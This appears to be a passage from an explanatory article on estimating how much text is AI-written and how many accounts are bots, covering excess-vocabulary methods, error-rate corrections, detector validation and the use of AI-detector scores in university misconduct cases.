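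The principle is easiest to see with one word. Suppose that the word appears in 0.1% of human abstracts and in 10% of abstracts that a model has edited, and that this year 1% of all abstracts contain it. If α is the share of edited abstracts, then

(1 − α) × 0.1% + α × 10% = 1%

and α is about 9%. This is the Rogan-Gladen formula with the word in the role of the detector. The word misses nine edited abstracts in ten, but that does not matter for the total.

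One word gives an unstable answer, so the full method uses many. For each text x, let P(x) be the probability of its words in human writing and Q(x) their probability in AI writing. The estimate is the α that makes the whole collection most probable, which means the one that maximises

sum over all texts of log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

Researchers can measure P in old texts, but to estimate Q they need examples that models have written or edited. Like a detector's sensitivity, Q can therefore go out of date when new models appear. If a newer model uses the word from the example in only 5% of the abstracts it edits, finding the word in 1% of all abstracts implies that about 18% are edited, twice the earlier estimate. A researcher who still uses the old Q will get too low a figure.

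Kobak and colleagues did not need Q in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024). They searched 14.4 million English abstracts from the medical database PubMed for words that were much more common in 2024 than expected from earlier years. The method is modeled on excess mortality, which compares the deaths in a pandemic year with the number expected without the pandemic. During the Covid pandemic, almost all the excess words were about content, such as "respiratory" or "remdesivir". The excess words in 2024 were almost all matters of style, such as "delves", and a new disease would not explain them.

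The gap between a word's actual and expected frequency is a lower limit on the share of abstracts that went through a language model, because every extra abstract with the word must have gone through one. Kobak and colleagues' best-known figure for 2024 is at least 13.5%.

Their follow-up, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), tightens the limit. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts in an open-access archive contained the word "these", against an expected 33%. The gap of 17 points is a lower limit on its own. But some of the edited abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, and the gap does not count them. Write q for the actual frequency, p for the expected one and β for the share that a model edited. Even if every edited abstract contained the word,

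β ≥ (q − p) ÷ (1 − p)

which is 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%. Kobak and colleagues take the highest limit they can find. It usually occurs where q is close to 1, so they assume that it lies near the true value and use it as an estimate. That is how they get from a quarter of abstracts, for "these" alone, to most publications.

Using the limit as an estimate calls for some caution, because choosing the highest of many limits favours those that are too high by chance. If p is close to 1, the formula also divides by a very small number, so a small error in p can change the limit considerably. With q at 98% and p at 95%, the limit is 60%, but it would be 50% if the true p were 96%, and 33% if it were 97%. The expected frequency p is projected from earlier years, and an error of one or two points is quite possible.

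### When people pick up the words themselves

Both word methods assume that human writing would have continued as before. If scientists pick up "delve" or "intricate" from the AI prose they read, the methods count them as AI users. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) explicitly treats the excess in its abstracts as a lower limit on direct AI use only if nothing else made the words more common, including authors imitating a style they have read elsewhere. It also measures the excess in abstracts from 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT. Any excess there shows how far ordinary changes in topic or formatting can mislead the method.

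That check cannot detect imitation, which began only after 2022. If imitation had raised people's own use of "these" from 33% to 38% of abstracts, the lower limit of 25% would drop to 19%. It would drop to zero only if imitation explained the entire rise, which is hard to believe of changes this fast and this large. Still, word counts cannot show how much of the excess is due to imitation.

A fixed list of words can also undercount AI text, because the words that models favour change. Bestvater and colleagues measured how often 27 words that AI favours, among them "delve", "pivotal" and "tapestry", appeared on web pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The rate rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2024, and was still 26 two years later. Over those two years, the share of .com pages that Open Pangram flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%, and the number of em dashes doubled. Someone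 using only the word list would have concluded that AI text stopped spreading in 2024.

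## How to validate a detector before relying on it

Botometer's critics and its developers both recommend testing a detector on the accounts under study before relying on it. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise researchers to inspect a substantial sample of both flagged and unflagged accounts. Anyone who publishes a bot count should check every flagged account, or a random sample if there are too many to check. If the accounts differ in language or topic, researchers should draw a separate sample from each group.

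Yang and colleagues, from the Botometer team, think the most accurate approach is to label a batch of bots and humans from the context under study and train a new classifier on them. When this isn't feasible, which they concede is often the case, researchers can use an existing tool but should avoid arbitrary cut-offs.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend Krippendorff's alpha for comparing the program's results with human labels:

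alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

A detector that flags 80 of 100 bots and 45 of 900 humans has an alpha of 0.67. A program that flags nothing has an alpha slightly below zero, even though it classifies 90% of the accounts correctly. But alpha can't be used to correct a count, because it combines false flags and missed bots into one number. Researchers should also publish the four counts behind it, so that readers can calculate precision, sensitivity and other accuracy measures.

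The Botometer team advises repeating an analysis at several thresholds. This works best if researchers correct each count for the detector's errors, because the corrected counts should then agree. Suppose that bots score 1.5 standard deviations above humans in the validation data, but that the humans in the study score 0.3 standard deviations higher than the validation humans. If 5% of the accounts in the study are bots, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives estimates of 22%, 13% and 9% at thresholds with false-positive rates of 22.7%, 2.8% and 0.3% in the validation data. The disagreement shows that the validation error rates are wrong for the accounts in the study. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the error rates are right. If the only difference from the validation data were that half of the bots scored exactly like humans, the estimate would be half the true share of bots at every threshold.

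### Preparing a count

Before labelling texts for a count, researchers need a written definition of what they are counting. Palmer (2026), in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?*, reports that academics have no consensus on what separates acceptable AI-assisted writing from dishonesty. Dycke and colleagues recommend choosing the definition to suit the purpose. Labelling whole documents suits a search for propaganda or bot networks, while a rule that allows polishing requires a definition based on what the writer asked the model to do. Researchers surveying finished texts cannot apply such a rule, because the texts do not reliably show what the writers asked for.

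The researcher then draws a probability sample, in which every item has a known chance of selection above zero. Because these chances are known, the researcher can weight the results to describe the whole population. Any exclusion narrows that population, so a study that drops short pages or undated articles measures AI text only among long pages or dated articles.

Researchers should measure a detector's false-positive rate on human-written text of the same kind they plan to study, as the web study did by running its detectors on old copies of web pages. They should measure it separately for each subgroup because the average changes with the mix. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of English pages and 5% of mixed-language pages. If the share of mixed-language pages rises from 5% to 25%, the overall false-positive rate rises from about 0.35% to 1.3%, and an analyst who still used the old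 average would mistake the extra false positives for an increase in AI text.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, since nobody knows which models and prompts people used or how much they edited the results. A researcher can generate texts with current models, edit some of them, and treat the worst plausible result as a lower limit. If s_min is that limit, the prevalence lies between

(F − f) ÷ (1 − f) and (F − f) ÷ (s_min − f)

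where F is the flagged share and f the false-positive rate. With 10% flagged, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of at least 60%, the range is 9.9% to 16.5%. Such a range is less quotable than a single figure, but it is honest about what the researcher does not know.

Researchers should fix the threshold before they score the population. Otherwise they can adjust it until the count matches their expectations, as the midterm researchers risked doing when they lowered theirs. Choosing the best of several detectors can also mislead them, because a perfect score may be luck. Suppose that a team tests 20 detectors on 3,000 human texts and that each has a true false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each detector has a 5% chance of flagging none of the texts, but if their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will flag none. The team should therefore test the detector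 it chooses again on new texts.

### How many human texts a test needs

The chance that a detector with a false-positive rate of f flags none of n independent human texts is (1 − f)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean result is good evidence that the true rate is below f. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n ≈ 3 ÷ f

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A test that does produce a false flag or two can still succeed, but it needs more texts:

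| Rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Texts needed if none is flagged | If one is flagged | If two are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

These numbers apply to each subgroup. A university that wants to rule out a false positive rate of 0.1% for native speakers, international students and students with autism needs about 3,000 texts from each group. This may be impossible for small groups, in which case the university should say that it does not know the rate.

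The texts must also be independent. If 600 students contribute five essays each, a detector that dislikes one student's style may flag all five. The effective number of texts is

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of texts per writer and ρ the correlation between errors on texts by the same writer. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 essays are worth about 2,140, and a clean result rules out 0.14%, not 0.1%. A clean result also gives no information about ρ, since there are no errors to compare. It is safer to use one essay per student, or one page per website.

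### Correcting a large count with a small labelled sample

Measuring the two error rates separately is one way to correct a count. Another is to label a random sample of the population and use it to estimate how far the program's total is off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this old idea from survey statistics into a general method. For a count of bots, it amounts to

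prevalence = flagged share of all accounts − (false flags − missed bots) ÷ n

where the false flags and missed bots are those found among the n labelled accounts. Suppose that a program flags 12.5% of a million accounts, and that in a random sample of 1,000 the researchers find 45 false flags and 20 missed bots. The estimate is 12.5% − 2.5%, or 10%.

The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ n + variance of the flags ÷ N)

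where N is the number of unlabelled accounts. With a million of them, the second term is negligible, so the width depends on how often the program errs on the labelled sample. The table compares this interval with the one from the 1,000 labels alone.

| Detector and population | Labels alone | Labels plus detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% positives, sensitivity 80%, false-positive rate 5% | ±1.9 points | ±1.6 points |
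| 10% positives, sensitivity 97%, false-positive rate 0.1% | ±1.9 points | ±0.4 points |
| 1% positives, sensitivity 20%, false-positive rate 2.45% | ±0.6 points | ±1.1 points |

The middle row is only a rough guide, because such a detector would make about four errors on 1,000 accounts. The last row uses the error rates implied by Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's tests of Botometer. With those rates, using the program gives a worse estimate than ignoring it. *PPI++* (2023) describes an improved version of the method that avoids this problem by setting a weight, λ, from the data. At λ = 1 it is the same as the original method, at λ = 0 it uses only the labels, and a poor detector gets a weight close to 0.

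Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the original method on problems with known answers. They needed 189 labelled images with an image classifier, and 449 without it, to show that more than a fifth of the galaxies in a large collection have spiral arms. When they treated the program's predictions as correct, the interval missed the true value in every application they tried. The method works even if the program is inaccurate or biased, but the labelled and unlabelled items must come from the same population, and the program must not have been trained on them. Labels from last year's election do not meet the first condition for a study of this year's.

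Labelling a random sample by hand works better for bots than for text, because an account has a history that someone can inspect. Nobody can label a random web page as human or AI-generated with certainty, and any mistakes by experienced readers would carry over into the estimate. If they wrongly labelled 1% of human pages as AI, they would add about a percentage point to the estimated share of AI text, which is more than the best detectors would add. For text, researchers mostly have to combine error rates measured on archived and newly generated samples. A university could get real labels for a few hundred essays by having students write in an editor that logs their work, provided that the students write as they would at home.

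### When the population changes

Researchers who track bots or AI text over several years cannot label a new sample every week, so they must assume that something about the old sample still holds. Wu and Resnick (2024) distinguish two such assumptions in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*.

Researchers who apply a bot detector to a new population can make one of two assumptions. The first is that bots still score like the earlier bots and humans like the earlier humans, and only their proportions have changed. The Rogan-Gladen formula relies on this assumption, as does a version of prediction-powered inference for changed proportions. The second is that an account with a given score is as likely to be a bot as it was before. Researchers who use Botometer's CAP on a new population make the second assumption, because the CAP's calculation assumes that 15% of accounts are bots.

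Wu and Resnick simulated data for which they knew the right answer, then applied both assumptions to each dataset. They labelled up to 2,000 of 20,000 items in an old population and estimated the share of positives in a new one.

| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True share | Estimate if scores within each class are stable | Estimate if the meaning of a score is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
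| Scores within each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Scores within each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Meaning of a score | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Meaning of a score | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even a weak classifier gave a good estimate under the right assumption, but under the wrong one, a strong classifier's estimate was off by a few points and a weak classifier's was useless. This is a strong reason to use the most accurate detector available even for counting, where errors can in theory cancel out.

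They found the same difficulty in real data. They had about 1,150 comments each from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube labelled for toxicity, all from August 2021, and used them to estimate the share of toxic comments in every week of 2022. Late in the year, Twitter was more toxic than Reddit under one assumption and less toxic under the other. The two estimates differed by much more than the sampling error, so an interval that covered only sampling error would have misled readers. The company behind the classifier also changed it without warning in May 2022, and the scores fell. Text detectors change too, so researchers should record the version and score old and new texts with the same one.

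For bots and AI text, the more natural assumption is that scores within each class are stable, because authorship comes first and shapes the text. But a new language model changes the scores that AI text gets, which breaks that assumption too. Wu and Resnick suggest using two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which their estimates agree. A better check is to label a second sample later and see what has stayed the same.

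Wu and Resnick also give advice that would have helped many bot researchers. Someone who needs only one estimate for one population, where both classes are common, should label a random sample and not use the classifier. If positives are rare, the classifier can help find them. Researchers can label a larger share of the high-scoring items than of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the imbalance. Error rates calculated from this sample without the weights will be wrong.

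### Why an accusation needs more evidence than a count

A corrected count does not help people who were wrongly flagged, so an accuser also has to state how likely the accusation was to be true before the flag. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) explains that the university, like most in Canada, decides misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning that guilt must be more likely than innocence. It cites a calculation by Bassett and colleagues for a detector that catches 90% of AI papers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. A flagged paper has a 48% chance of being AI-written if 1% of all papers are, and a 96% chance if 20% are. The advisory concludes that a university cannot tell which rate applies.

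That conclusion is too strong. False flags cannot make up more than a share f of all papers, so the share of flags that are wrong is at most

f ÷ F

In the example, the detector would flag 1.9% of the papers in the first case and 18.8% in the second. A university that knows only the flagged share and the 1% false-positive rate can work out that at least 47% of the flags are right in the first case and at least 95% in the second. However, it needs the false-positive rate for its own students, which few universities have measured. The result is also an average, so a student whose supervised writing closely resembles the flagged paper is less likely to have cheated than the average flagged student.

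Most of the tests Mount Royal cites date from 2023 and 2024, so its other evidence is weaker against the best current detectors. But one of its objections applies however accurate a detector is, which is that an AI score gives the student and the instructor nothing they can check, unlike a plagiarism report, which points to a source they can both read.

This is why many universities require independent evidence. San José State University's *Academic Integrity Policy* allows faculty to use only approved detectors, and to consider a report only alongside other evidence. Several South African universities also treat detector reports as supporting information, according to ITWeb. The University of the Witwatersrand has never used detectors and would reconsider only if accurate enough tools appeared. It does not define "accurate enough", but the rule of three offers a way to do so. The University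 of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* defends the software, arguing that much of the criticism concerns poor free tools and that a high score does not automatically lead to an allegation.

In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, a memo from Washington State University's vice provost, Davis (2026) reports that a third of the university's hearings on AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's report was the only evidence. Those students may have used AI, but the university put them through hearings without enough evidence to decide whether they had.

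An instructor who has seen the score tends to read formal vocabulary and predictable structure as signs of AI text, although both are common in student essays. Someone who does not know the score should therefore compare the essay with the student's supervised work. The University of Glasgow bans detectors and relies on academic judgement, which avoids this bias but also leads to false accusations. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, readers who seldom used language models did about as well as chance.

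Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) finds that procedures at all 140 UK universities rely increasingly on signed declarations, oral examinations and admissions, with fewer safeguards than student unions might expect. An oral examination can show whether a student understands the essay but not who wrote it, since an honest student may be nervous and a dishonest one may have studied the text. An admission is weak evidence if the alternative is a long hearing with a harsher penalty.

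The student also needs a chance to reply. A policy Sciuk quotes on Berkeley College's library website requires faculty to contact a suspected student and let them explain and present evidence. At Washington State, only the instructor could see Turnitin's report, so students could not raise problems in advance. Mondaq's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* describes an Adelphi University student who sued after a score of 100% led to a misconduct finding, arguing that he had not had a fair and impartial opportunity to be heard. The student ombudsman for England and Wales has told universities to consider whether detectors are biased against disabled students and those whose first language is not English. One complaint it published, Library Learning Space reports, came from a student with autism who had received a mark of zero.

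A student can't meaningfully answer a detector's score without knowing which version produced it, what threshold the university uses and how often the detector wrongly flags similar work. If the university ignores drafts and notes, an innocent student may have no way to show that they wrote the work.

Some detectors could help by giving no verdict in doubtful cases. In 2024, Turnitin stopped showing scores between 1% and 19% because false positives are more common in that range. *Unmasking Social Bots* (Giroux, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2024) describes a bot classifier that reports how uncertain it is about each account, separating uncertainty due to ambiguous data from uncertainty due to the model's own limits. The paper proposes acting on an account only when the classifier's uncertainty is low, and collecting more data otherwise. The same rule makes sense for essays, but someone still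 has to check that the confident verdicts are reliable by testing the detector on essays known to be written by humans.

### A university that screens 10,000 essays

Suppose a university plans to run a detector on 10,000 essays a year. It first decides how many false flags it will accept, then tests the detector on essays its students wrote before ChatGPT. The next table covers the case where the detector flags none of these old essays. The last two columns give the smallest share of flags that should be right, on average, if the detector then flags 200 or 20 of the new essays.

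| Old essays tested | Highest plausible false-positive rate | Expected false flags in 10,000, at most | Flags right if 200 are flagged | Flags right if 20 are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 50% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 95% | 50% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 99.5% | 95% |

After testing the detector on 3,000 old essays, the university can be fairly confident in a flag if the detector flags 200 new essays, but not if it flags 20. The number of false flags also varies by chance, so when 10 are expected, there can easily be 15. Even if the false positive rate is 0.01%, the chance of at least one false flag among 10,000 honest essays is 63%. So the university needs to give students a right of reply however good the detector is.

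To be 95% sure of expecting no more than one false flag, a university has to test a detector on about three times as many human essays as it screens. Washington State ran 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in the autumn of 2024, so it would have needed about 446,000 human essays for the test. The memo estimates that a false-positive rate of 1% would have produced about 1,485 false flags. This is a maximum, because it assumes that students wrote every assessment. If models had written a fifth of them, the figure would be about 1,190, still far more cases than a university can hear with care.

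Running the detector on fewer students' essays is easier than testing it on more old ones. If the university checked only 50 essays that instructors already had reason to doubt, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 0.05 false flags on average. The doubts would need to come from something other than style, or the university would mostly be selecting the students whom detectors tend to misjudge.

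Old essays are a safer test if they never went through the detector company's system. Melbourne explains that Turnitin trained its detector partly on student writing from its own archive. If a university submitted its old essays to Turnitin at the time, the detector may have learned from them, and few false flags would be weak evidence of its accuracy. Privacy law may also limit what a university can upload. Dalhousie University, for example, says Nova Scotia law bars it from submitting student work to any AI detector.

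### What to publish with the figure

During the dispute over the sale of Twitter, Elon Musk's lawyers used Botometer to claim that 33% of "visible accounts" were "false or spam". According to Giroux and colleagues, one of the tool's creators called the figure misleading. The number alone does not tell a reader which accounts counted as visible, what score made an account false, or how often the program was wrong. Anyone who publishes a share of bots or AI text should report:

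- the definition, including how much automation or AI text is enough to count;
- the population, the dates, the sampling method and everything that the researchers excluded;
- the detector's name and version, the date on which they ran it, the threshold and when they chose it;
- the raw flagged share, separately from any corrected estimate;
- the number of known-human items tested in each subgroup and the number wrongly flagged, instead of only a percentage;
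- the source of the sensitivity, including which language models or kinds of bot it covers;
- the corrected estimate, with an interval that reflects uncertain error rates and shows how the result changes under other assumptions;
- the results of inspecting flagged and unflagged items by hand, where that is possible;
- the account names, web addresses or texts, or a way for other researchers to get access to them.

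Someone who accuses a single writer should also disclose how many texts they checked before finding this one, and why they checked it.
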